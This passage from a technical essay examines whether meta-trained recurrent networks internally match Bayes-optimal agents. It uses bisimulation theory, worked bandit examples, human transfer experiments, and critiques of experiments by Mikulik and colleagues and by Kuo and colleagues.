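*Logical, Metric, and Algorithmic Characterisations of Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2011) explains that an exact criterion works badly for probabilities because it treats two processes that differ by a tiny probability as no more alike than two that do completely different things. Researchers therefore measure a distance between machines.

Antoine Girard and George Pappas applied approximate bisimulation to nonlinear dynamical systems in 2005, and Mikulik and colleagues describe their own relaxed test as similar in spirit. *Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP* (2016) requires the outputs of paired states to be within a tolerance ε of each other instead of equal. Each step of one machine must still have a matching step in the other that leads to another pair. *Distribution-based Bisimulation and Bisimulation Metric in Probabilistic Automata*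 (2015) defines the distance between two probabilistic machines as the smallest tolerance for which such a pairing exists. The distance can include a discount factor, so that differences that appear only after many steps count for less.

As an example, compare the counter with a machine that starts from the prior Beta(2,2) and so gives heads a probability of (n_H+2)/(n+4). Pair the states that have equal counts. The difference between their predictions is

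(n_H − n_T) / ((n+2)(n+4))

which is largest in size after three heads or three tails in a row, when it is 3/35, or about 0.086. The two machines are therefore approximately bisimilar with a tolerance of 0.086 for sequences of any length, and no smaller tolerance is enough.

However, allowing a tolerance doesn't reveal the internal workings of a deterministic machine. If the outputs of two deterministic machines differ by at most ε on every sequence, we can pair the states they reach on the same sequence, and this pairing is an approximate bisimulation with tolerance ε. The distance between the machines is therefore the largest difference in their outputs. The relaxed test of Mikulik and colleagues can reveal more because it uses a function between states, learned from examples, and measures how well that function works.

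A network also needs to distinguish fewer states if its predictions only have to match the Bayes-optimal ones approximately. The counter has to keep (8,8) and (9,9) apart, but after another head its predictions from them are 0.526 and 0.524. A network could merge the two with almost no increase in log loss. No function could then recover the exact counts from its memory. Mikulik and colleagues note that if regularization, which penalizes complicated solutions, is too strong, the network may be unable to represent as many states as the Bayes-optimal agent has, making computational equivalence impossible.

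### Why the difficulty of the function matters

A network's memory consists of continuous numbers, and two different histories almost never produce exactly the same numbers, so the exact definitions are nearly useless for real networks.

A leaky counter keeps one number for heads and one for tails. On each toss it multiplies both by 0.99, then adds 1 to the number for the side that came up. It predicts by using these numbers in the counting rule in place of the true counts. Heads-tails gives (0.99, 1) and tails-heads gives (1, 0.99). In exact arithmetic, no two histories give the same pair, so the leaky counter retains the full history, as a recorder does. For two different histories of equal length to give the same pair, 0.99 would have to solve a polynomial equation whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1, which is impossible.

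If a machine never merges histories, the transitions condition can always be met. Each of its states belongs to one history, so we can map that state to the state another machine reaches on the same history. This map preserves transitions whatever the other machine is, even if it has a different prior or is unrelated to coins, so only the outputs condition can fail.

We therefore learn little from the fact that a function exists, but we can learn a good deal from how hard it is to compute. For nearly every sequence of 20 tosses, we can recover the true counts by slightly correcting the leaky counter's two numbers for the leak and then rounding them. With 200 tosses, the 2^200 possible histories produce values between 0 and 87, and many of these are too close together for any computer to distinguish. A simple function that works on the short sequences will fail on the long ones. Mikulik and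 colleagues therefore fit their function, a small neural network, on some episodes and test it on others, where a function that had only memorized the first set would fail.

A simple function from the network's memory to the Bayesian state still doesn't prove that the network has done the inference. If a network only records each toss in its own slot, adding up the slots gives the counts, without any need for a neural network. If it instead records each sequence as a random code number, the function needs a table with 2,097,151 entries for 20 tosses, even though the network has done no more inference. The useful comparison is between how hard it is to compute the Bayesian state from the network's memory and how hard it is from the raw history. For coins, computing it from the raw history is so easy that there is little room for a difference. In a task such as the one with about 259 million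 possible codes, that computation takes a great deal of work, so a simple function from the memory would be much more informative.

### State errors, output errors and time

In the other direction, from the Bayesian state to the network's memory, the error indicates how much the network distinguishes histories that the Bayesian agent treats as the same. The counter's state (1,1) corresponds to two memory states of the leaky counter, one for each order of the two tosses. The function with the smallest squared error sends (1,1) to their average, (0.995, 0.995), which has a squared distance of 0.00005 from either state. A machine that stores the exact counts together with the last toss, written as 1 or −1, also has two states for (1,1), but their squared distance from their average is 1, which is 20,000 times as large. Exact simulation fails for both machines, but the leaky counter comes much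 closer to merging the two histories.

However, the leaky counter makes slightly wrong predictions, while the machine with the larger error makes perfect ones because its predictions don't depend on the last toss. The error also depends on the scale of the stored values. If the last toss were stored as 0.01 or −0.01, the squared distance would fall to 0.0001 without any change in behavior. State dissimilarity, the error in the mapped states, should therefore be read alongside output dissimilarity, the error in the predictions made from those states. If state dissimilarity is large and output dissimilarity is small, the network probably keeps extra information that its predictions don't use.

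Comparing two machines over time provides another kind of evidence. If a function preserves transitions exactly, two machines that match at one step match at every later step. Machines that match only approximately can drift apart. After ten heads and then ten tails, the leaky counter gives heads a probability of 0.477, close to the counting rule's 0.5. After 200 heads and then 200 tails, it gives 0.126, while the counting rule still gives 0.5. In a test of 20 tosses the leak looks like a small inaccuracy, but the growing difference shows that the machine weights recent tosses more heavily and never acts as though it has seen more than about 100 of them.

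The test of Mikulik and colleagues captures only part of this. At each step they compare the mapped state with the state that the other agent actually reached on the same inputs, and they compute one output from the mapped state. They don't run the agent forward from the mapped state. For the counter, a small error in the mapped state would usually shrink during such a run. Starting with one head too many changes the first prediction from 1/2 to 2/3, but changes the prediction after n tosses by less than 1/n. In a recurrent network the error may not shrink, because a mapped state can lie slightly outside the region that the network's ordinary histories reach, and training doesn't control what the network computes from there.

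## Optimal action can need less than the posterior

For a coin predictor, matching the Bayesian agent's outputs goes a long way toward matching its states, because log loss has a single best prediction after every history, and together these predictions distinguish all the counts. Optimal actions reveal much less about an agent's states. A choice between two arms depends only on which arm is better, so an agent can treat very different posteriors alike if they lead to the same choice. When two choices are equally good, optimal agents may also choose differently.

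### A bandit with three pulls

Suppose arm A always pays 0.5, while arm B pays 1 with unknown probability θ and 0 otherwise. Every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. The agent has three pulls, and their rewards count equally. Pulling A gives no information about θ, so the agent's posterior depends only on B's successes and failures. The posterior starts at Beta(1,1), written (1,1). Each success adds one to the first number, and each failure adds one to the second.

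We can find the best policy by working backward. On the last pull only the expected payoff matters, so the agent should pull B if the posterior mean is above 0.5 and A if it is below.

Now suppose that two pulls are left and B has failed once. The posterior is (1,2), with a mean of 1/3. Pulling A twice earns 1. Pulling B earns 1/3 on average, and even a success would only raise B's mean to 1/2, so the last pull is still worth 0.5. The total is 5/6, and the agent should choose A. If B has succeeded once, the posterior is (2,1). Pulling B then earns 2/3 on average. The last pull is worth 3/4 after another success and 1/2 after a failure, which gives

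2/3 + 2/3 · 3/4 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 4/3

Pulling A first would give only 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6, so the agent should stay with B.

The first pull of B earns 1/2 on average and leads to the two cases above with equal probability, so the expected total is 1/2 + 1/2 · 4/3 + 1/2 · 1 = 5/3. Starting with A gives at most 19/12, or about 1.58. The optimal policy, which we call stop-at-failure, therefore starts with B and switches permanently to A after any failure.

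### More than one best policy

If B succeeds and then fails, the posterior is (2,2) and B's mean is 1/2, so the last pull is worth the same on either arm. The first-pull policy, which stays with B if the first pull succeeds and switches to A if it fails, regardless of later results, therefore also earns 5/3. An agent that breaks the tie at random, with any probabilities, does equally well.

Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* that when choices have equal expected payoffs, any distribution over them is a valid solution, because a Bayes-optimal agent considers only the expected return. In the example, A's last payment is certain and B's is a gamble. A risk-averse person would choose A, but an agent that maximizes expected reward has no reason to prefer it.

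The two policies choose differently in one episode out of six, and in those episodes each gives zero probability to the other's choice. The KL divergence between them is therefore infinite, even though both are optimal. This is why Mikulik and colleagues compared the behavior of their bandit agents only by reward.

### Two states for five posteriors

The stop-at-failure policy produces only histories in which A follows every failure of B. Across these histories, the Bayesian machine uses five different posteriors to make its three choices, while the policy needs only two states, "on B" and "on A".

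| Posterior | When it occurs | State of the policy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | At the start | On B | B |
| (2,1) | After one success | On B | B |
| (3,1) | After two successes | On B | B |
| (1,2) | After a failure, and still after A is pulled | On A | A |
| (2,2) | After a success and then a failure | On A | A |

The third column maps each posterior to a policy state, and this mapping preserves every transition. For example, a failure takes the Bayesian machine from (2,1) to (2,2) and the policy from "on B" to "on A". In state-machine terms, the two-state policy simulates the Bayesian machine.

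No function works in the other direction, from the policy's states to the Bayesian machine's. Such a function would have to map "on B" to (1,1), because those are the start states. After a success, the policy is still "on B" but the Bayesian machine is at (2,1), so the function would also have to map "on B" to (2,1).

With the coin, the counting machine was the smallest machine that made the right predictions, so the theorem on one-way simulation guaranteed that a network with the same predictions had the counts somewhere in its memory. In this bandit, the smallest machine has two states, so the theorem guarantees only that the memory of a network with the same choices determines which arm it is on. A network could earn the highest possible reward and retain nothing else. Finding the posterior in a bandit agent's memory would therefore reveal something that its choices did not already imply,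 though researchers could also find it in a network that simply recorded its history.

Optimal behavior does not have a unique smallest machine. The first-pull policy needs three states, one for the start and one for each arm it may settle on. Neither policy simulates the other, because they choose differently after a success and a failure.

The gap narrows in longer games. With four pulls, a success followed by a failure leaves two pulls. Trying B again and then choosing the better arm has an expected reward of 1.05, compared with 1 for choosing A twice, so an optimal agent has to distinguish this history from an initial failure. But once it moves to A, it no longer needs to distinguish between posteriors, because A gives no information and trying B becomes less valuable as the pulls run out. In the bandits of Mikulik and colleagues, with two uncertain arms and 20 pulls, the right choice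 depends on much more of the history.

Their method is also restricted to self-produced histories. To compare the agents' states, they had to give both agents the same experience, so they let the trained network play and fed its actions and rewards to the Bayes-optimal agent. The comparison therefore covers only posteriors that the network's own choices lead to. In the three-pull game this leaves out only (1,3), the posterior after two failures of B, but in longer games it leaves out many more if the network abandons an arm early.

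### Changing the payoff

Suppose the agent learns after the second pull that A's reward on the third will be only 0.4. If B failed and the agent then pulled A, B's posterior mean is 1/3, so A is still the better choice. If B succeeded and then failed, the mean is 1/2, so B is better. The two-state agent is in the same state in both cases, so it can't choose correctly in both. It does best by choosing A, which loses 0.1 in one episode out of six. Its average total reward is then 1.6, compared with about 1.617 for the Bayesian agent.

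Other payoffs distinguish other agents. The next table gives the optimal last choice for each history. To give each policy more leeway, we let it assign a new choice to each of its states once the payoff is known.

| A's last payoff | B failed, A pulled | B succeeded, B failed | B succeeded twice | Policies whose states can cope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | B | B | B | Both |
| 0.4 | A | B | B | First-pull only |
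| 0.6 | A | A | B | Stop-at-failure only |
| 0.8 | A | A | A | Both |

The Bayesian machine handles every row because it compares B's posterior mean with A's current payoff. Its state describes B, so it remains useful when A changes. This is much of what we expect of a belief. Someone who believes that a bridge is weak can use that belief to decide whether to drive across it, what to charge for insuring it and where to shelter in a storm. A state that records only "don't cross" helps only with the first decision. Two agents can perform identically on one goal and differently on the next, and the difference shows which of them had the more general state.

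However, the expected payoff on a single last pull depends only on the posterior mean, so it cannot distinguish the posteriors (1,1) and (2,2), which have the same mean. A bet that pays 1 if the next two pulls of B both succeed can distinguish them. It is worth 1/3 under (1,1) and 3/10 under (2,2), so an agent offered 0.32 instead should refuse the payment in the first case and accept it in the second. Bets on longer runs depend on higher moments, and the moments together determine the posterior.

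Changing the payoffs can also show that an agent has no single belief. Grau-Moya and colleagues use an argument from Daniel Ellsberg's experiments on ambiguity, or uncertainty with unknown probabilities. If a box holds an unknown mix of red and green marbles, where green wins and red loses, an agent might avoid it because it expects mostly red. That same expectation would make the box attractive if the payoffs were swapped. An agent that avoids the box both times can't be maximizing expected reward under one fixed prior.

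A trained network may fail this test even if its memory holds the complete posterior. The Bayesian machine adapts to a new payoff only if something works out the new best choice from its state. A network trained with A fixed at 0.5 may have that number built into its weights and no input that signals a change, so it would keep choosing as before. Poor choices after a change are therefore weak evidence that the posterior is missing. A fairer test would freeze the part of the network that updates its memory and retrain only the part that turns memory into choices. Retraining that second part cannot separate histories that the memory has merged.

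### The Bayesian transfer test

Perception researchers met the same problem when studying people. Bayesian decision theory describes an ideal observer with a prior over states of the world, a likelihood that relates those states to noisy sensory evidence, and a gain function that assigns a value to each outcome. People come close to this ideal in many experiments. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argue that such a match is necessary but weak evidence that people compute this way. They describe a process that combines perceptual cues almost optimally but bears little resemblance to Bayesian decision theory. *A nonlinear updating algorithm captures suboptimal inference* goes further and argues that in most experiments simpler algorithms can reach Bayes-optimal behavior without direct access to priors, likelihoods or gains.

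The simplest alternative to a Bayesian observer is a learner with a look-up table. Such a learner could acquire a good response for each combination of conditions by trial and error, without representing the prior, the sensory noise or the gain function. Maloney and Mamassian therefore proposed transfer tests, in which the subject learns one of these components in one setting and then has to use it in a new combination, such as a known prior with a new gain function or a new level of sensory noise. A Bayesian observer should respond well immediately, whereas a learner with a look-up table has no entry for the new combination and needs practice with feedback.

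Maloney and Zhang (2010), in *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action*, judge that people passed the test in several experiments. In one series, by Trommershäuser and colleagues, people had 700 milliseconds to touch a green circle on a screen. They practiced for several hundred trials, which let them learn how widely their touches scattered. Touching a red circle, which could overlap the green one, carried no penalty during practice, but the experimenters then added one. The best place to aim depended on the positions of the circles, the size of the penalty and the person's own scatter. People aimed close to the best point, and their aim showed no trend over the first trials, as it would have if they had been learning where to aim by trial and error. This is close to the bandit with a changed payoff, since people used what they had learned about their scatter for a goal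 they had not practiced.

People failed when the goals were more complex. When other experimenters used two penalty regions of different value, people tended to err toward the line of symmetry, where the best aim point had been in the simpler displays. When people had to touch two targets in succession within a time limit, they gave slightly more time to the first even if the second was worth five times as much. A look-up table doesn't explain the successes, but these failures suggest that some of the successes may have relied on simple features of the displays.

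Most later tests changed the evidence but not the goal. In *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020) asked people to find a hidden octopus from eight scattered dots. The octopus's color showed whether its position came from a narrow or a wide distribution. After three blocks with low and medium scatter, the experimenters added a high level. For the narrow distribution, an ideal observer would cut the weight given to the dots from about 0.47 at medium scatter to 0.18 at high scatter. In the first experiment, people gave the high-scatter dots about as much weight as the medium ones. In the second, the experimenters told people that the two distributions differed in width. People then reduced the weight, but it remained far above the ideal. People who saw all three levels from the start also fell short of the ideal, so transfer was not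 the only difficulty.

This last result points to a weakness in the test, because someone who combines evidence in a Bayesian way but misjudges how reliable it is will also miss the ideal. Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, tried to separate misjudged reliability from non-Bayesian combination. From each person's earlier responses, they estimated how reliable that person took the prior and the evidence to be, predicted how the response should change in a new combination, and divided the actual change by the predicted one. A score of 1 means full Bayesian transfer and 0 means none. When people saw a familiar prior and a familiar level of scatter together for the first time, the scores averaged about 0.5. When the level of scatter was new, the median was about 0.85 if it lay between levels used in training and 0.35 to 0.4 if it lay beyond them. Performance on the new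 combinations didn't improve from the first ten trials to the last ten, so people were not simply learning them during the test.

A related method looks for a single prior that explains choices under different goals. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* tested people on one task about gains and another about losses. A model with one prior for both tasks fitted their choices better than a model with a separate prior for each. This is evidence for a shared component, though fitting existing choices is a weaker test than predicting people's responses to a new goal.

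In *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) switched people between combinations of prior and cost function that have the same optimal policy. A learner that has only the policy should perform as before, since the best responses have not changed. As Lin and colleagues explain, a learner that computes its policy from the prior and cost function should get temporarily worse while it relearns them. The results supported the Bayesian account when people estimated time intervals but not when they adapted their movements to rotated visual feedback. People thus seem to use different strategies in different tasks, and there is no obvious reason to expect trained networks to be more uniform.

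### Training on many goals

The two-state policy is partly a product of narrow training. An agent that trains on many reward functions can't build its memory around one of them, so it should need to track more of the posterior. In the bandit, how much more depends largely on when the agent learns its goal.

Suppose A's payoff varies between episodes but stays constant within each, and the agent learns it before the first pull. The stop-at-failure policy is optimal when the payoff is 0.5, but at 0.4 the only optimal policy is the first-pull policy, which requires remembering only the result of the first pull. A network could learn a small policy of this kind for each range of payoffs and never represent a posterior, however many payoffs it trained on.

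The pressure does return if the goal arrives after the evidence. Let A pay 0.5 on the first two pulls, then draw its last payoff at random between 0 and 1 and announce it just before the third. The best first two choices don't change, but the agent now has to be ready for any payoff. If B's posterior mean is m and the agent acts as if it were m′, its average loss is

(m − m′)² / 2

This is half the squared error of a prediction, and it is smallest only when m′ = m. Random late payoffs therefore turn the last choice back into a prediction task, and an optimal agent has to distinguish the means 1/3, 1/2 and 3/4.

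The pressure to separate the histories with means 1/3 and 1/2 is weak, however. An agent that merges them does best to treat both means as 3/8, and it then loses 1/576 per episode, about 0.0017 out of an expected total reward of 1.73. Reinforcement learning estimates the value of choices from noisy rewards, so it could easily miss a difference of a tenth of a percent. A network trained to predict B's outcomes directly would get a much clearer signal to separate the two histories.

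The set of goals also determines what the agent has to retain. If training only randomizes the payoffs of one last pull, the agent needs only the posterior mean, so it doesn't have to distinguish (1,1) from (2,2). Goals about the past can require more than the posterior. If the agent might be rewarded for reporting whether B's first pull succeeded, it has to distinguish success-then-failure from failure-then-success, which lead to the same posterior. An agent needs exactly the full posterior if its possible goals cover everything B might do in the future and nothing else.

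Training can sample only some of those goals, and an agent might handle the ones in between by interpolation. The people Lin and colleagues tested did much better inside the range they had trained on than outside it, and the researchers suggest that the participants had learned an approximation that worked only within that range. Doing well on a goal far outside the familiar kinds would therefore be more informative than doing well on many familiar ones.

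## Experiments that compare the states of recurrent agents with Bayesian states

Researchers can't tell from an agent's optimal behavior what its memory holds, so they have to examine the memory itself. Mikulik and colleagues (2020) did this for recurrent networks on small prediction and bandit tasks. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to more varied tasks and compared two ways of training an agent.

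### Fourteen tasks, ten networks each

In the ten prediction tasks of Mikulik and colleagues, each episode has one hidden parameter and 20 observations. Three tasks use coins, whose biases are uniformly distributed in one task, tend toward 0 or 1 in another (a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior), and favor tails in the third (Beta(1, 5)). Three use a source with three possible symbols, two use numbers from a normal distribution with an unknown mean, and two use waiting times from an exponential distribution with an unknown rate. The paper's other four tasks are two-armed bandits, two with rewards of 1 or 0 and two with normally distributed rewards. In one of the bandits, the arms have different priors, Beta(2, 1) and Beta(1, 2), so their expected rewards before any pull are 2/3 and 1/3.

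Each network had an input layer, a layer of LSTM memory cells and an output layer, all 32 units wide for prediction and 256 for bandits. An LSTM stores two numbers per unit, so the memory state consisted of 64 or 512 numbers, while a Bayesian agent needs to store only two to four for any of these tasks. In principle, layers of three units would be enough for the prediction tasks, but the smallest networks took longer to train and converged less steadily. For each task, Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting weights.

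To compare behavior on the prediction tasks, they gave the network and the Bayesian agent the same observations in 500 episodes and added up the KL divergences between their predictions. On the bandits they compared total rewards, scoring each pull by the chosen arm's true average payoff instead of the reward received, to reduce the effect of chance. By both measures the trained networks came very close to the Bayesian agents.

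The ten networks also reached this point in much the same way. At regular intervals during training, Mikulik and colleagues measured how far each network's behavior was from that of every other network and of the Bayesian agent, then drew a map on which similar agents lie close together. The networks spread out at first and then converged on the Bayesian agent, learning different parts of the episode at different times. In their published reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, the researchers add that training ran 10 to 1,000 times longer than the networks needed to converge. This result supports their claim that Bayes-optimal behavior is a fixed point of training, meaning that a network that reaches it stays there, at least for this architecture and these tasks.

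### From one memory to the other

To compare internal states, Mikulik and colleagues first gave the meta-trained and Bayes-optimal agents the same inputs. On the bandit tasks, the trained network generated these inputs by playing. Each step then gave a pair of states, one from each agent.

They next reduced the network's state to the same number of dimensions as the Bayesian state by keeping only its top principal components, the directions along which the states vary most. In the trained networks, these two to four components accounted for 88 to 97 percent of the variation. They also rescaled each dimension of both states so that all varied by the same amount.

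They then trained a small neural network, φ, to predict one agent's reduced state from the other's, fitting it on 500 episodes and testing it on 500 others. State dissimilarity is the mean squared error of φ on the test episodes. Because of the rescaling, a φ that always gave the average state would have an error of about 1.

To measure output dissimilarity, the researchers put the state that φ produced into the other agent and compared that agent's output with the output of the agent they started from. When the receiving agent is the network, φ supplies values for only two to four of the 64 or 512 directions in its state, so they set the rest to their averages over 500 episodes.

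Mikulik and colleagues tested maps φ in both directions. When φ mapped the network's state to the Bayesian state, both the state error and the output error were small on nearly all tasks, so the Bayesian agent approximately simulated the network. When φ mapped the Bayesian state to the network's, the state error was usually small but the output error often was not, so the network did not always simulate the Bayesian agent well. The evidence for computational equivalence is therefore good in only one direction.

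### Untrained networks pass part of the test

In the prediction tasks, the mapping that works well is from the network's state to the Bayesian state, as the theorem on one-way simulation leads us to expect. But the theorem doesn't imply that this mapping is easy to compute. Mikulik and colleagues found that a small neural network could compute it from a few directions in the memory, and that it still worked on new episodes. In their reply published by NeurIPS, they take this as a sign that training organizes the memory smoothly.

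A control experiment by Mikulik and colleagues, which ran the same analysis on untrained networks with random weights, weakens this inference. On the bandit tasks, the untrained networks had low state errors, often not significantly different from those of the trained networks. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect". A large random recurrent network is likely to map each history to a different memory state, so φ can extract the counts from that state even though the network never learned to record them.

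A recurrent agent can score well on a state comparison without storing the exact count of heads. Suppose a memory cell loses a tenth of its value at each step and adds 1 whenever the coin lands heads. If the coins' biases are uniformly distributed, the best linear function of the cell's value explains about 97 percent of the variance in the number of heads after 20 tosses. This is because recent tosses roughly indicate the coin's bias, and therefore how many heads came before. With the count scaled to unit variance, the mean squared state error would be only about 0.03. But the estimated count would typically be off by about one head, which shifts the predicted probability of heads by about 0.05.

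An untrained network fails the output test, because its predictions or choices are not those of a Bayesian agent. Low state error is therefore evidence about training only when output error is also low, or when state error is much lower than in an untrained network. The share of variation in the leading directions isn't useful evidence about training either, because it was higher before training than after on ten of the fourteen tasks.

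The control matters most for the bandits, where finding the success and failure counts in an agent's memory would provide evidence that its rewards don't. But if the counts can be recovered equally well from a random network, finding them in the agent does not show that training put them there.

### Why the network simulates the Bayesian agent poorly

Mikulik and colleagues suggest that the outputs match poorly in the reverse direction because the networks' states are probably not minimal. For example, the states may still distinguish between different orders of the same tosses. The reservoir effect fits this explanation, since it suggests that networks start out with such distinctions.

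However, unused extra information doesn't quite explain the pattern of errors. It should make the state error large and leave the output error small, as with the coin predictor that also stored the last toss. In the reverse direction, Mikulik and colleagues found mostly small state errors and larger output errors.

Reducing the states to a few directions might be enough to produce this pattern. Suppose a coin network stores the two counts in two units with large values and its current prediction in a third unit whose values vary little, and its output layer uses only the third. The principal components would capture the counts and almost none of the third unit's variation. φ would reproduce the retained directions perfectly, so the state error would be zero. But with the discarded direction fixed at its average, the network would make almost the same prediction after every history, so the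 output error would be large. The simulation would fail the test even though the network's full state is an exact function of the counts.

An easy way to check this would be to set the minor directions of the network's own states to their averages and measure how much the output changes. If it changes about as much as in the reverse test, the cause is the reduction, not a lack of minimality. Mikulik and colleagues report no such check. Their explanation may still be correct, but their measurements don't rule out the reduction.

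### The reviewers' objections

One reviewer of the paper by Mikulik and colleagues could not tell how much of the structural result was due to the map φ, since a neural network with three hidden layers can compute very complicated functions. The reply published by NeurIPS was that the reduction to principal components limits the information φ receives, and that "no amount of expressivity in the map" can fix a simulation that fails because one state would have to map to two.

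The second answer is right but applies only to the reverse direction. The reviewer is worried about the direction in which simulation succeeded, where a powerful φ can merge states that the network keeps apart and do part of the counting itself. The limit on φ's input helps there by ruling out a φ that works through all 512 numbers. However, the untrained networks went through the same reduction, and their states still mapped well to the Bayesian states on the bandits.

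The same reviewer asked for a comparison with an agent that has little or no memory. Mikulik and colleagues added feedforward networks that see only the last k observations. Short windows greatly impaired performance. On some tasks, such as those with three symbols, extending the window to the full episode brought performance almost to the LSTM's level. On other tasks, performance leveled off further below the LSTM's. Performance therefore depends on memory, and access to the whole history isn't always enough to do nearly as well as the LSTM.

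But the reviewer wanted to see the state comparison applied to a limited agent, to test whether it would detect an agent that isn't Bayesian. The results for the window agents cover only performance. An agent with a window of 20 would be especially useful because its input contains the whole history, so a good φ could recover the Bayesian state exactly from that input, no matter how badly the agent predicted.

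Another reviewer considered the study mostly confirmatory and wanted Mikulik and colleagues to state alternative hypotheses and run experiments to separate them. In the reply published by NeurIPS, the researchers agree that this is worth pursuing, and observe that if training converges, theory rules out alternatives in behavior but does little to constrain structure. This concedes the main point, since the alternatives concern structure. For example, state errors should grow differently with episode length in an exact counter, a leaky counter and a recorder, and the study didn't test for this.

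The reviewer also noted that the tests used only the tasks the networks had trained on. In response, the researchers ran networks trained on 20-step episodes for up to 1,000 steps, and report that they generalized "surprisingly well" for reasons nobody understands. Like the 30-step runs, this is evidence against a simple lookup table. It is weaker evidence about the extra distinctions in memory, because the longer episodes came from the same kinds of task and the test compared performance rather than states.

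The trained network generated the inputs for the bandit comparison. To check whether this mattered, the researchers repeated the analysis with inputs from the Bayes-optimal agent, which changed the numbers slightly but didn't affect their conclusions. The area chair who recommended accepting the paper by Mikulik and colleagues had a more general doubt, that tasks with exact solutions seem "fundamentally different from problems of real significance".

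### Training an agent to predict as well as to act

Kuo and colleagues made the tasks harder in several ways but could still solve them exactly. Their first task is the two-armed bandit with uniform priors, now with 40 pulls. In a second class of tasks, each arm switches between a good and a bad state with probability 0.1 per step. The Bayesian agent tracks the probability that each arm is currently good, which drifts back toward 0.5 when the agent stops pulling that arm. If the good state pays off with probability 0.9 and the bad state with probability 0.1, one success raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.9. If the agent doesn't pull the arm again, it falls to 0.82 on the next step and about 0.76 on the one after.

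Two more classes use the Tiger problem, a standard example in the study of decisions under uncertainty. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. Opening the treasure's door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1. When the agent listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.8 in the easier version and 0.7 in the harder one. The tiger stays where it is in one class and changes sides with probability 0.1 at each step in the other. The agent's belief is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. At an accuracy of 0.7, a first sound from the left raises it from 0.5 to 0.7, and a second raises it to about 0.84 if the tiger can't move and about 0.82 if it can.

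The oracle bandit has 11 arms, and the agent gets six pulls. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. The eleventh arm, the oracle, gives a tenth of the winning arm's number, so a reward of 0.3 identifies arm 3. In the last task, the agent chooses the speed of a cart on a track to reach a hidden goal at one end or the other. The reward is the negative of the distance to the goal, plus noise.

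Kuo and colleagues trained two agents on each task. The reward-only agent has a recurrent layer of 256 units, a narrow bottleneck layer of 4 to 16 numbers, depending on the task, and then the layers that choose the action. Training adjusts all of its weights to increase the reward, much as in the 2020 bandit experiments.

The predictive agent has the same layers and sizes, but its training separates remembering from acting. Its bottleneck outputs the mean and spread of a probability distribution over hidden variables. Two extra networks use this distribution and the chosen action to predict the next observation and the next reward. The errors in these predictions train the recurrent layer and the bottleneck. A penalty also discourages the distribution from changing unless the change improves the predictions. The layers that choose actions receive only the bottleneck's output and learn from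 reward, and this learning does not affect the memory. Training takes 30 to 40 percent longer than for the reward-only agent.

The penalty discourages storing distinctions that don't help with prediction, which nothing in the earlier experiments did. Prediction also gives the memory a clearer training signal than reward does.

### Equal returns, different states

Both agents came close to the Bayes-optimal return on most tasks, so comparing returns would have shown little difference between them. Kuo and colleagues then fitted φ in both directions, as in the earlier experiments, but always used inputs generated by the Bayes-optimal agent. They fitted the recurrent layer and the bottleneck separately. The table gives the state errors for the bottleneck, in hundredths, averaged over at least five training runs.

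| Task | Network to belief, reward-only agent | Network to belief, predictive agent | Belief to network, reward-only agent | Belief to network, predictive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Changing bandit, identical arms | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Changing bandit, arms with different payoffs | 0.34 | 0.93 | 3.49 | 1.45 |
| Tiger, accuracy 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
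| Moving tiger, accuracy 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Cart | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

When φ goes from the belief to the network, the predictive agent has a lower error than the reward-only agent on every task. Its bottleneck holds less information that the belief doesn't determine, so it is closer to minimal. The results in the other direction are more mixed. On the second bandit with changing arms and the Tiger tasks in the table, one can recover the belief slightly more accurately from the reward-only agent. These errors are tiny for both agents and vary a good deal between runs, but they don't fit the claim by Kuo and colleagues that the predictive agent has the lowest errors in both directions on the changing bandits. On these tasks, both agents' bottlenecks hold the belief but differ in how much else they hold.

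This result also supports the idea of non-minimal states better than the 2020 experiments did. On the changing bandit with identical arms, the reward-only agent's recurrent layer has a state error of 0.103 in the direction from belief to network, about four times that of its bottleneck. Its output error is 0.022, almost the same as the bottleneck's 0.021. Unused extra information should increase the state error in this way without changing the output error. The comparison still calls for some caution because Kuo and colleagues don't explain how they put different networks on a common scale.

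The predictive agent's recurrent layer is further from the belief than the reward-only agent's on the two-armed bandit and on both versions of the stationary Tiger task. On the bandit, the error from belief to network is 0.214 for the predictive agent's recurrent layer and 0.114 for the reward-only agent's. Predictive training therefore brought only one narrow layer close to the belief, and the recurrent layer that feeds it may retain a lot more.

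The distinction matters for the claim of computational equivalence because only the recurrent layer carries the network's state from one step to the next. The network computes the bottleneck from that layer at each step, and the bottleneck doesn't feed back into it. Kuo and colleagues describe the bottleneck's representation as close to equivalent to the Bayesian one, and their results support this. However, the network as a whole doesn't meet the definition, because the belief does not determine its recurrent state. More exactly, the network contains a readout that tracks the belief.

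Removing the penalty moved the bottleneck's states further from the Bayesian ones on most tasks, though not on the changing bandit with identical arms. The effect was largest on the oracle bandit, where the output error from belief to network rose from 0.03 to 0.59 while the state error barely changed. Using the reward signal to train the memory as well brought the bottleneck slightly closer to the Bayesian state on the two-armed bandit but generally not on the other tasks, so the match seems to come mostly from training on prediction. On the oracle bandit, errors were high with one or two numbers in the bottleneck's distribution and stayed low for larger sizes up to 32.

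### Powerful maps

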